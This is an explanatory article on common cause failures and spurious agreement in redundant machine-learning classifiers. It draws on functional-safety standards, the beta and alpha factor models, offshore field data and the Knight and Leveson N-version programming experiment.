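# Common cause failures in redundant machine-learning systems, and how they differ from spurious agreement between models

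## Redundant classifiers and the ways a vote can go wrong

Redundancy, in engineering, means building more copies of a component than the task needs, so that the system can survive or detect the loss of one. Aircraft with electronic flight controls, for example, often carry three copies of critical parts. The extra copies provide little or no benefit when a single cause makes several of them fail together, which safety engineers call a common cause failure.

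A developer who does not trust a single machine-learning model can likewise run several and compare their answers, hoping that the others will catch or outvote one model's mistake. But a shared cause, such as the same mislabelled training data, can make them all fail together. Models can also give the same wrong answer by coincidence, which is called *spurious agreement*. Comparing the answers does not distinguish the two problems, but they need different remedies.

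### Detecting a fault and masking it

A redundant system has two or more *channels*, each a complete path from input to output. In a machine-learning system, a channel is usually one model with its sensor and computer. How the system can respond to a fault depends first on how many channels it has.

When a system has two redundant units, a comparator checks whether their outputs match and raises a flag if they don't. Flad, Leyer and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* that this arrangement can only detect errors. The comparator can't tell which output is wrong, so recovery has to come from elsewhere, such as a reset or a supervising controller. One encryption circuit in the survey holds its last output until its two halves match again.

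A third channel makes *masking* possible. A majority voter passes on the output that at least two channels share, so the system carries on without interruption. This is a 2-out-of-3 vote. More generally, an M-out-of-N vote accepts an output when at least M of the N channels give it. More channels can in theory absorb more faults, but Flad and colleagues judge that going beyond three often adds cost for little gain.

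When a voter masks a broken channel, it also hides the fact that the system has lost its spare. Practical designs therefore generally combine masking with error detection (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*). The voting machinery can also fail. Defects in the logic that managed the redundancy caused most of the problems in flight tests of the AFTI F-16, an experimental fighter (Butler, 2008, *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance*).

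### Fault, error and failure

Avizienis and colleagues distinguish between three terms that everyday speech uses interchangeably. A *failure* occurs when a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the cause of an error, and it can lie dormant for years until some input activates it.

If a model that reads handwritten digits saw almost no fours with a closed top during training, the resulting gap in what it learned is the fault. An image of a closed-top four activates the fault, the model's internal scores shift towards nine (the error), and the model outputs the label 9 (the failure). *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) describes the same chain in slightly different words, saying that certain triggering inputs uncover "insufficiencies" in the model.

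The chain repeats one level up, because a component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it. If one channel outputs a wrong label, the redundant system has a fault, but the vote may still prevent the whole system from failing. Machine-learning researchers use "error" for the wrong answer itself, which is a failure in the older vocabulary. A channel with a 1% error rate therefore fails on one input in a hundred.

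### Why a classifier's mistakes are systematic

Safety standards also sort failures by cause. IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic and programmable systems, calls a hardware failure *random* when it results from degradation and occurs at a random time. A *systematic* failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", in the standard's wording as quoted in Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014). Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or similar factors removes it. The practical difference, according to Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification*, is that a systematic fault repeats whenever its triggering condition returns.

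A trained classifier's wrong answers fit the second description. Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that the same input always produces the same output, right or wrong, unless the model keeps learning in use. Doran and Reif (2020) tested this in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* by presenting one image 10,000 times to a trained digit classifier, and they got the same result every time.

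Running the same model again, or running a second copy of it, does not provide an independent opinion. Identical copies do protect against random hardware faults, such as radiation flipping a bit in one computer. But Avizienis and colleagues write that the channels need separate designs and implementations to protect against a reproducible design flaw.

A network's failure can depend closely on the exact input. Doran and Reif took eleven handwritten eights that one network had misread and rotated each through a full circle, and the network recognised every one at some angles. A system in service could not use this directly, because picking a good angle requires knowing the answer.

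Not everyone classifies machine-learning faults as systematic. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) holds that all machine-learning models are stochastic and so subject to random errors. *VEDLIoT* (2022) also rejects the assumption that software has only systematic faults, citing the probabilistic nature of deep learning. By contrast, *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) compares biased datasets and fragile models to ordinary software bugs, but acknowledges that IEC 61508 does not explicitly address machine learning.

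Much of this dispute comes down to where the chance enters. It enters during training, through random starting values and whichever examples the developers happened to collect. It enters again in operation, through the inputs that happen to turn up. Neither makes a finished classifier waver on a given image. (A model that samples its output at random, as chatbots commonly do, is a real exception.)

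Pai builds a definition of failure probability on this point. Let 1(x) equal 1 when the model is wrong on input x and 0 when it is right, and let Pr(x) be the probability that x comes up. Then:

Pr(failure) = Σₓ 1(x) · Pr(x)

All the randomness comes from the input distribution, Pr(x), so an error rate of 1% describes a model together with a stream of inputs. If the inputs become foggier, the rate changes even though the model has not.

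Sources also disagree about whether such a rate belongs in a safety argument. According to a note in IEC 61508, reproduced in the mailing-list post *Systematic and random error in systems*, engineers can predict random hardware failure rates reasonably well but not systematic ones. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) goes further and calls hardware techniques inapplicable to machine learning. Pai is more permissive but sets a demanding condition, that someone first characterise the inputs carefully.

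### Three classifiers and one vote

Suppose three image classifiers each read a handwritten digit and output one of ten labels, 0 to 9. They are different models, not copies. Each is wrong on 1% of images, and a 2-out-of-3 vote combines them. For an image of a 4, the possibilities are these:

| Labels from the three models | Voter's output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 4 | Correct |
| 4, 4, 9 | 4 | Correct; the vote masks one fault |
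| 4, 9, 7 | None | No majority, so the system notices a fault |
| 9, 7, 1 | None | No majority, so the system notices a fault |
| 4, 9, 9 | 9 | Wrong, with one model dissenting |
| 9, 9, 7 | 9 | Wrong, with one model dissenting |
| 9, 9, 9 | 9 | Wrong and unanimous |

When a single model is wrong, the others outvote it, as the designers intended. Some hardware systems would then disconnect the dissenting channel. That makes less sense with classifiers, because one that misreads one image in a hundred will very probably read the next one correctly.

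When no two labels match, the system has no answer, but it can detect this and reject the input. The value of a rejection depends on what the system can do next. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) presents architectures designed around such rejections. A car that cannot identify a road sign can check GPS data or alert the driver, but an aircraft in flight cannot simply stop. In the paper's experiments on three tabular and three image datasets, voting left the fewest misclassifications of the architectures compared, but it also lost some correct classifications.

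The last three rows are the dangerous ones because the voter outputs a 9 as if it were correct. Three matching nines even look more reliable than a correct answer that won two to one. A *joint failure* is any case in which two or more models are wrong on the same input, whether or not their labels match. This vote outputs a wrong label only when there is *same-wrong agreement*, meaning that at least two models give the same wrong label.

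### What counts as the same answer

The table applies only if the voter can recognise when outputs match. This is easy in traditional hardware that uses exact-match voting, where, as Butler describes, the channels hold identical data and any differing bit may indicate a failure. Different models, however, may encode the same answer differently. In Doran and Reif's experiments, one type of network output ten bits with a single 1 marking the chosen digit, while another output a numerical weight for each digit. Two such networks can both identify a digit as 4 but output different bit patterns.

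Voting on each bit separately is worse. *Adaptive Fault Masking With Incoherence Scoring* (2008) shows that this method can produce an output that none of the modules gave. Suppose three classifiers label an image of a digit as 3 (0011), 5 (0101) and 6 (0110). The majority in each position gives 0111, or 7. This can help with hardware faults that flip scattered bits, since the majority may restore the right word even when every module is wrong. But the binary codes of class labels don't reflect what the digits look like, so votes for 3, 5 and 6 give no reason to think the digit is a 7.

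The voter therefore has to compare what the outputs mean, which for a classifier is the label. Other outputs need more judgement. Two steering angles match if they are within some tolerance of each other, but Butler warns that such thresholds are hard to set, because tight ones cause false alarms and loose ones let failures through. Two written answers may match in substance even if they use completely different words.

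The choice also affects how often wrong answers agree. Two models that misclassify the same digit may well pick different labels if there are ten to choose from, but they always agree if the task is only to tell odd from even.

### Independence, and how far models depart from it

Two models err *independently* if knowing that one is wrong on an input doesn't help predict whether the other is. The probability that both are wrong is then the product of their separate error rates. Two of the classifiers in the example would both be wrong with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or on one image in 10,000. If the two were always wrong on the same images, they would fail together on one image in 100. How much redundancy helps depends heavily on where a real pair falls between those figures.

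The *error correlation*, ρ, is the correlation between two models' right-or-wrong records over the same inputs. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same inputs.

*Conditional independence* is a weaker property than independence, meaning that the models err independently once some third fact is fixed. For example, nine images in ten might be clear and never misread, while the tenth is smudged and each model misreads 10% of smudged images. Each model's overall error rate is then 1%. Among smudged images the two err independently, so both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them. That is one image in 1,000 overall, ten times the figure for full independence. The correlation between their errors is only about 0.09, so joint failures can be ten times as frequent even when the correlation looks negligible.

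Doran and Reif tested pairs of digit classifiers on 10,000 images and counted how often both gave the same wrong digit. Two convolutional networks, a standard design for images, misread 42 and 39 images. If their errors were independent, they would both misread about 0.16 images on average, but they gave the same wrong digit on 24. Doran and Reif also paired the first network with a simpler, fully connected one that misread 160 images. Independent errors would produce about 0.7 joint failures, but this pair gave the same wrong digit on 19 images. These counts exclude images that both networks misread as different digits, so they may understate the joint failures.

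The test is small and the networks are old, but the gaps are too large to be due to chance, so the errors in these pairs are clearly not independent. The counts are not enough to determine why. The networks might make the same mistakes because they all learned from the same 60,000 images. Some test digits may also be so badly written that almost any reader would mistake them for the same wrong number.

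When two of the three classifiers output 9 for an image of a 4 and the voter accepts it, the matching labels alone don't show whether one cause affected both models or two separate errors coincided. Avizienis and colleagues observe that faults with a common cause generally produce similar errors and independent faults usually produce distinct ones, but they allow for exceptions in both directions. Under the definition from the technical report ISO/TR 12489 in IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* entry, items can also fail in the same way from different causes.

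## Common cause failure as functional safety defines and counts it

Functional safety is the branch of engineering for equipment that must work correctly to prevent accidents, such as the valves that shut off a leaking gas pipeline. Its practitioners have long had to decide whether components that failed together had a shared cause, and they have simple formulas for how much such a cause reduces the benefit of redundancy. Engineers developed these methods for hardware, and the formulas only partly fit trained classifiers.

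### Four criteria for a common cause event

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps a database of multiple failures at nuclear power plants. The coding guide for the database sets four criteria for a common cause event:

1. Two or more components fail or become degraded.
2. They do so within a time window that matters, meaning close enough together to put the plant's safety function in doubt.
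3. A single shared cause and coupling mechanism account for the failures.
4. The failures lie inside the boundary of the components themselves.

The time window exists because two pumps that break three years apart, with a repair in between, never leave the plant without a pump. Its length varies between industries. Rausand and Lundteigen quote two definitions in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*: a nuclear one that requires the faults to exist simultaneously or within a short interval, and a NASA one that allows a system's whole mission. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) studied Norwegian oil and gas installations and counted failures as common cause only if they were discovered in the same test or at the same time in operation. They acknowledge that this misses some cases, because an uncorrected root cause can make a second component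 fail months later.

A case in the same study illustrates the component boundary. During a fire, several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly, which at first looked like a typical common cause failure. But one hydraulic unit powered all the valves, and a recent overhaul had probably left air in its lines. Hauge and colleagues concluded that the reliability calculation should ideally include the hydraulic unit as a separate component. This mostly affects how the analyst counts the failure, since a shared unit defeats the redundancy either way. The analyst should count it once, as a failure of that unit. A single camera that feeds three classifiers would get its own entry for the same reason.

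### Root cause and coupling factor

The third criterion has two parts. The *root cause* is the event or defect that makes a component fail, and the *coupling factor* is the shared property that lets that cause affect several components.

The NRC's guidance gives the example of two identical electronic devices that both fail in excessive heat. The root cause is each device's susceptibility to heat, and the coupling factor is that the devices are identical and in the same hot place. If one had been in a cooler room, the heat would still have broken the other, but the plant would have kept a working device.

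A coupling factor doesn't cause any failure by itself. If one technician calibrates every level transmitter on a tank, for example, nothing goes wrong until the technician makes a systematic error, and then all the transmitters give false readings together. Better training makes that error less likely, and measuring the level by two different principles makes one error less likely to affect both instruments.

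Maintenance records often don't identify the root cause. Hauge and colleagues describe valves that stuck during a test, worked again after cleaning and lubrication, and went back into service without anyone finding out why they had stuck. Because the records gave so little detail, the researchers sorted the failures into categories that combined root causes with coupling factors. US nuclear analysts have codes for causes such as design errors, environmental stress and inadequate maintenance, as well as a code for "unknown".

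### Two standards, two definitions

IEC 61508 defines a common cause failure as the result of one or more events that cause two or more separate channels to fail concurrently, "leading to system failure". ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, defines it as the failure of two or more elements resulting directly from a single event or root cause, either inside or outside the elements. Unlike IEC 61508, ISO 26262 does not require the whole system to fail.

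The two definitions differ when the system survives the failure of some of its channels. If a shared cause disables two channels of a 2-out-of-4 system, the system keeps working with the other two. This is a common cause failure under ISO 26262, but not under a strict reading of IEC 61508. Hauge and colleagues discuss this case and count it, reserving the term "complete" for events that disable the system. Their choice makes sense for measuring how often shared causes disable channels, because events that the system survives are also evidence.

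The wider definition also suits classifiers better. A smear on a shared lens might cause three models to label a 4 as 9, 7 and 1. The voter would reject the image, so the system would not output a wrong label. But one cause would still have made all three models fail, and their wrong labels might match on the next image.

### Common mode, cascading and dependent failures

*Dependent failure* is the broadest of the related terms and includes common cause failures. ISO 26262 defines it purely statistically, as failures whose probability of occurring together differs from the product of their separate probabilities.

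Another kind is the *cascading failure*, in which one component's failure causes another's. When one of two pumps stops, the other may have to carry the full load and burn out. The technical report ISO/TR 12489 excludes such cases by requiring that common cause failures "are not consequences of each other". Hauge and colleagues left cascades out of their study, partly because the usual mathematical models of common cause failure don't accommodate them.

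In a *common mode failure*, several components fail in the same manner. ISO 26262 and Hauge and colleagues treat this as a special case of common cause failure, so under their definition calling a failure "common mode" implies a shared cause. ISO/TR 12489 defines the term more broadly and does not require a shared cause.

Only the broader definition can include spurious agreement. If two classifiers label a 4 as a 9 by coincidence, they have failed in a common mode without a common cause. The smeared lens is the reverse case, in which one cause produces three different wrong labels. Engineers sometimes use "common mode" and "common cause" interchangeably, but with classifiers that would hide a distinction they need to make.

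### The beta factor model

The *beta factor model* estimates how much shared causes reduce the benefit of redundancy. Suppose a pipe has two valves, either of which can shut off the flow. Each valve develops faults at a rate of λ per hour, and these stay hidden until the next test or emergency. Engineers test both valves every T hours and repair any faults they find.

The model splits each valve's failure rate, λ, into two parts. A fraction β of that rate, βλ, comes from shared causes that disable both valves at once. The rest, (1−β)λ, comes from independent failures of that valve.

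The quantity of interest is the mean probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that neither valve will close when an emergency arrives at a random moment. It takes three steps to derive:

- **One valve alone.** After t hours, the chance that a valve has failed is about λt, provided this is small. The average over the interval from 0 to T is λT/2.
- **Two independent failures.** The chance that both valves have failed separately by time t is ((1−β)λt)². The average of t² over the interval is T²/3, so this part comes to ((1−β)λT)²/3.
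- **One shared failure.** A shared cause acts like a fault in a single component with failure rate βλ, so this part comes to βλT/2.

Adding the last two gives the model's result:

Mean probability of failure on demand ≈ ((1−β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

The first term has a 3 where squaring the one-valve average of λT/2 would give a 4, because both valves are most likely to be broken late in the interval, long after the last test. They fail independently at any given moment, but the shared test schedule makes them more likely to be out of action together, as with the smudged digits.

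The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) reproduces a fuller version from IEC 61508-6, the part of the standard that gives guidance on such calculations. That version adds repair times and the failures that automatic diagnostics detect, and it reduces to the formula above when both are zero.

Suppose λ is 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one failure in 114 years, and the valves have a test once a year, so T is 8,760 hours. One valve alone would have a mean probability of failure on demand of about 4.4 × 10⁻³. For the pair, the result depends on β:

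| β | Independent failures | Shared failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 20% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁴ |

With a β of 10%, the pair is about 18 times as likely to fail as two fully independent valves. Shared failures account for about 95% of the total at that β, and they outweigh independent ones whenever β is above about 0.6%. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by integrity level, from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. Going by this probability alone, the pair falls in the level 4 range if β is 0 or 1%, and in the level 3 range if β is 10%.

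Under this model, redundancy also has a limited benefit. The total cannot fall below βλT/2, however rarely the valves fail independently. This minimum is β times the figure for a single valve, so if β is 10%, adding a second valve can make the system at most ten times as reliable.

A third channel doesn't remove the ceiling. In a 2-out-of-3 vote, the independent term is three times as large because any of three pairs of channels could fail. IEC 61508-6 also multiplies β by 1.5, so a β of 10% for a pair becomes 15%. With the same failure rate and test interval, the probability of failure on demand is about 7.1 × 10⁻⁴, higher than for the two valves. Designers accept this because a 2-out-of-3 vote prevents one faulty channel from shutting down the plant unnecessarily.

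The 61508 Association applies the same correction to a complete shutdown system with three pressure transmitters, a controller and two valves. Raising β for the transmitters from 10% to 15%, together with a smaller correction for the controller's inputs, lowers the system's risk reduction factor (one divided by the probability of failure on demand) from 777 to 717. The two valves contribute most of the risk, so the change is modest and better transmitters would help little. Roughly nine-tenths of the valves' contribution comes from shared failures.

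### How engineers choose β

The beta factor model has become the default choice because IEC 61508 includes it, according to a literature review by Punnekkat of Mälardalen University. But the standard applies to all industries, so practitioners in each must work out how to implement it.

Few companies have enough records of joint failures to measure β directly, so Annex D of IEC 61508-6 provides checklists for estimating it. An engineer awards points for safeguards such as physical separation between channels, different designs, staff training and control of the environment, and a table converts the total into a value of β. For two channels, β ranges from 0.5% to 5% for the electronics that make the decision and from 1% to 10% for sensors and valves.

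The engineer scores detected failures separately. Diagnostics that run often enough may detect the first channel's failure before the shared cause disables the second, so the engineer can assign a lower β to these failures when diagnostics are strong.

The checklists score measures that should reduce joint failures, not the failures themselves, so a high score is not evidence that the measures have worked. The blog post *Typical Common Cause?* points out that Annex D is only guidance, and describes engineers who habitually enter 2% for β in their software. The 61508 Association, by contrast, reports that engineers typically choose the most conservative value without a proper evaluation. Because β can dominate the result, choosing it by habit in either direction undermines the rest of the calculation.

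### What field data show

Hauge and colleagues set out to replace expert judgement with evidence. They worked with staff from six installations to search about 12,000 maintenance notifications for dangerous failures that had stayed hidden until a test or a real demand. They then identified those where similar components had failed from the same root cause at about the same time.

| Equipment | Hidden dangerous failures | Of these, in common cause events | Suggested β | Value in 2013 handbook |
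|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 12% | 5% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 20% | 5% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 11% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 15% | 7% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 15% | 6% |

The suggested values are at least twice those in the industry's handbook. All seven are above 10%, the most the Annex D checklist can produce for a pair of sensors or valves. Hauge and colleagues conclude that earlier reliability predictions for redundant systems may have been too optimistic.

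The suggested β is lower than the raw share of failures in common cause events, which for shutdown valves is 68 out of 279, or 24%. The raw share covers every valve of a given type, including valves in different parts of a plant that do not back each other up, whereas β describes a redundant pair.

These figures are uncertain. Some installations had no common cause events for certain types of equipment, while others had many. The totals are also small, with only 19 of the fire detector failures belonging to common cause events. The researchers also had to judge from brief notes whether failures shared a cause.

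They also recorded *potential* common cause failures. When they found a systematic failure in one component, such as an installation error, they considered whether it could have affected several. If so, they used the failure to identify weaknesses but not to estimate β, since no joint failure had happened. They note that a potential common cause failure always has the properties of a systematic failure, but not every systematic failure is a potential common cause failure.

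An NRC report warns that uncertainties in its models could also lead them, in some cases, to overstate the potential for common cause failure, which would affect decisions about risk. One difficulty is choosing which components to group together. Analysts usually group those with a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment, but too broad a group would make unrelated components look as though they could fail together.

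### When only part of a group fails

The beta factor model has a single parameter, so in its basic form a shared cause disables either one channel or all of them. This doesn't limit the model when there are two channels, but in a group of three or more, a shared cause may disable some channels and leave the rest working.

The *alpha factor model*, which is common in US nuclear risk assessments, gives each possibility its own parameter. In a group of m components, αₖ is the fraction of failure events in which exactly k components fail. If nₖ is the number of such events on record, then:

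αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Suppose the records for groups of three pumps contain 100 failure events. One pump failed in 95 of them, two failed in 3, and all three failed in 2. The alpha factors are then 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. If a plant needs only one working pump, only the 2 events in which all three failed would have left it with too few. If it needs two, the 5 events in which at least two failed would have done so.

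A single β cannot reproduce both the number of events that disabled all three pumps and the number that disabled at least two. The 100 events involve 107 pump failures, 12 of them in shared events, which suggests a β of about 11%. But the beta factor model would treat those 12 failures as 4 events that each disabled all three pumps, whereas 2 events actually did so and 5 disabled at least two.

The greater detail requires more data. Events that disable three or four components at once are rare, so analysts often have to pool records from many plants. They may also count an event only fractionally when they doubt its cause was shared.

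### Limits for software and trained models

Neither IEC 61508-6 nor the Norwegian field data provides a β for two programs or two trained models. The formulas in Annex B of the standard are for evaluating the probability of hardware failure, and the checklists in Annex D cover hardware-related common cause failures. Hauge and colleagues left logic units, the part of a safety system that runs the software, out of the Norwegian data because the installations' records had no dedicated way of labelling them.

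Another problem is that the formula describes components that work at first, break at a random moment and stay broken until the next test. This fits a corroding valve but not a classifier, whose flaws are present from its first day in service. The classifier's chance of misreading the next image depends on the image, not on how recently someone tested the model. Testing twice as often would halve the shared term for valves, but it would not reduce a classifier's errors unless someone also corrected the model.

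β can also be applied to a probability of failure per input instead of a failure rate. If each of two models is wrong on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that both are wrong is ((1−β)p)² + βp. With an error rate of 1% and a β of 10%, both models would be wrong on about 11 inputs in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 if their errors were independent.

This version can still mislead, as the example of the smudged digits shows. There, two models are both wrong on 10 images in 10,000, which a β of about 9% reproduces. But the same β gives the wrong answers for three models:

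| Images per 10,000 on which | Actual number | Beta factor model with β ≈ 9% |
|---|---|---|
| all three models are wrong | 1 | 9 |
| at least two models are wrong | 28 | 12 |

Multiplying β by 1.5, as IEC 61508-6 does for a 2-out-of-3 vote, raises the figure of 12 only to about 16. The beta-factor model is inaccurate here because it assumes that a shared event disables every channel at once, whereas a smudge only makes each machine-learning model more likely to err. Alpha factors could match both of the actual numbers, but they would change with the mix of images, as error rates do.

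It is also unclear which errors should count towards β. It covers only failures from a shared cause, and matching wrong answers are not enough to establish one. Doran and Reif's two convolutional networks made about 40 errors each and had 24 wrong answers in common. If all 24 were common cause failures, β would be around 60%, far above any of the values for valves and detectors. Maintenance staff can check two failed valves for sand, but justifying a β for two networks would require comparable evidence of why each one misread the digit.

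## Why separately built systems fail on the same inputs

People can rarely tell why a neural network misread a digit by looking at the numbers inside it. Conventional programs are easier to examine because someone can read the code and find the mistake. Since the 1980s, software engineers have done this to study why programs written by separate teams fail together.

### N-version programming

Copies of a program share its faults. To address this, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed *N-version programming* in the late 1970s. N teams write a program from the same specification without communicating, and a voter compares the outputs. The method relies on independent work making similar errors unlikely, an assumption Avizienis called its "fundamental conjecture."

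If the versions fail independently, none has to be especially reliable. Three versions that each fail on one input in 1,000 would lose a 2-out-of-3 vote on only about three inputs in a million. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the savings people expected. Some engineers wanted to compare two versions instead of checking test results by hand, assuming that matching outputs were correct. Another suggestion was to buy programs by mail order from hobbyists. The Airbus A310 already used two different programs to control its slats and flaps.

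### Twenty-seven versions and a million tests

Knight and Leveson gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. It described a simple anti-missile program that takes up to 100 radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and determines whether to launch an interceptor. One condition is whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The tests were different for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

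The researchers then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. They counted a failure whenever a version crashed or any of its 241 output values differed from the reference.

Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a 2026 blog post. They failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight versions failed. Under independence, the count would have a standard deviation of about 11, so the observed count was about 100 standard deviations too high. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence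 level.

Programs written at different universities also failed on the same inputs, so attending the same university did not explain the overlap. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on all of them. Version 20 failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the failures had been independent, the two versions would have failed together less than once on average.

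Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the code, and about half were shared by two or more programs. Some of the unshared faults were simple slips, such as a mistyped array index that caused 1,297 failures. The shared faults tended to be subtler. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but can give a different answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer also overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line.

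Versions that shared a fault did not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine fault made versions fail together on only eight inputs. The straight-line fault caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) later explained that many joint failures came from faults that seemed unrelated, sometimes in completely different parts of the programs. Even with the code available, it could be hard to see what two failures had in common.

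### The criticism and the reply

Avizienis and several former students objected that the experiment had tested casual programming rather than N-version programming. They criticised its use of student programmers, its short specification, its lack of a required development method and its acceptance tests of only 200 inputs.

Knight and Leveson replied that the 200 tests were an entry requirement, which the programs faced after the students had done their own testing. They added that the programs in their experiment failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates had been published. They also doubted that professionals would make more varied mistakes. One participant with over ten years of professional experience and a student with none made mistakes that caused their programs to fail on the same inputs.

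The critics pointed to their own experiment at UCLA, where only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that a vote depends on whether failures coincide, which the UCLA team had not tested. They added that the team's 64-page specification fixed so much of the design that the versions had little room to differ.

Another dispute was over what counts as a system failure. One critic, Mark Joseph, argued that a vote gives a wrong result only if the wrong outputs match, whereas Knight and Leveson counted every input on which a majority of versions failed. They replied that a system that produces no output has also failed. Joseph's count is suitable if the system can safely stop, and Knight and Leveson's is suitable otherwise.

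A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later repeated the test on 20 new versions of a different program and also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. Better development may still reduce the number of shared faults. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports two similar faults among 12 versions in a more tightly managed experiment, compared with seven among NASA's 20 and eight among Knight and Leveson's 27.

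Voting can reduce failures even when versions don't fail independently. On average, Knight and Leveson's versions failed on about 40 inputs per million in groups of three, compared with 700 individually. But *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions. The average improvement was smaller in NASA's experiment, where groups of three failed about a quarter as often as single versions.

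### The difficulty function

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown mathematically why programs written by independent teams should not be expected to fail independently. They modeled writing a version as drawing a program at random from all those the development process could produce, each with its own probability. The *difficulty function*, θ(x), is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on input x.

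The derivation takes five steps:

1. On a given input x, one version fails with probability θ(x).
2. On a random input, one version fails with the average of this probability, E[θ] = Σₓ θ(x) · Pr(x), where Pr(x) is again the probability that x comes up.
3. On a given input x, two versions drawn independently both fail with probability θ(x)².
4. On a random input, both therefore fail with probability E[θ²] = Σₓ θ(x)² · Pr(x).
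5. By the definition of variance, E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The term (E[θ])² is the rate at which two versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if all inputs that can occur are equally difficult. Otherwise it is positive, so two versions fail together more often, on average, than this rate.

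Suppose that 99% of inputs are easy, with θ = 0.001, and 1% are hard, with θ = 0.5. Then:

E[θ] = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.006

E[θ²] = 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² ≈ 0.0025

If two versions failed independently, both would fail with probability 0.006², or about 0.000036. The actual probability is about 70 times as high because about 83% of a version's failures happen on the hard inputs. When one version fails, the input is therefore probably hard, and the chance that the second version also fails rises from 0.6% to about 42%.

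The third step assumes that the teams work without copying or communicating. Their versions still fail together, because they all receive the same inputs. The smudged digits likewise made classifiers fail together. The derivation doesn't settle whether difficulty counts as a common cause, since it requires only that some inputs make more versions fail than others do.

A high θ does not by itself make failures dependent. If every input had a θ of 0.3, the versions would fail often but independently. Versions can also fail together on inputs that aren't hard for people to think about. Bishop describes one way this can happen, called *error masking*, when a program combines several conditions with a logical OR. The result is true if any condition is true, so a mistake in one condition shows only when all the others are false. Those inputs are the same for every version, so unrelated mistakes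 can surface together. The anti-missile program contains many ORs, and Bishop suggests that it may be close to a worst case.

The model describes averages over the versions that teams might write, so a particular pair might never fail together. Nobody can calculate θ for a new project without commissioning many versions. But the model does rule out assuming that a pair's failure rate is the product of its two channels' rates. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) explains that if two channels each fail on one demand in 1,000, it is wrong to assume that the pair fails on one in a million, even though the pair may be much more reliable than either channel.

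### When teams use different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's model draws every version from the same development process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. Methods A and B then have their own difficulty functions, θ_A and θ_B, and the probability that a version from each fails on a random input is:

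E[θ_A · θ_B] = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov(θ_A, θ_B), is positive if the two methods tend to produce versions that fail on the same inputs. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, and then the versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the example above, suppose that method B also has a θ of 0.5 on 1% of inputs, but that none of these overlap with method A's 1%. Each version still fails on about 0.6% of inputs. The probability of a joint failure is now 0.98 × 0.001² + 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.001, or about 0.000011. That is less than a third of the probability if failures were independent, and over 200 times lower than when both methods have a θ of 0.5 on the same inputs.

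Bishop reports a case of negatively correlated failures in programs for a nuclear reactor protection system. Certain faults in one program could only produce a wrong 1, and faults in a similar part of another could only produce a wrong 0, so these faults could not make both programs wrong at once. Littlewood and colleagues nevertheless saw no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real project. A second development method may also be so much less reliable than the first that two versions built with the first would make a safer pair than one from each.

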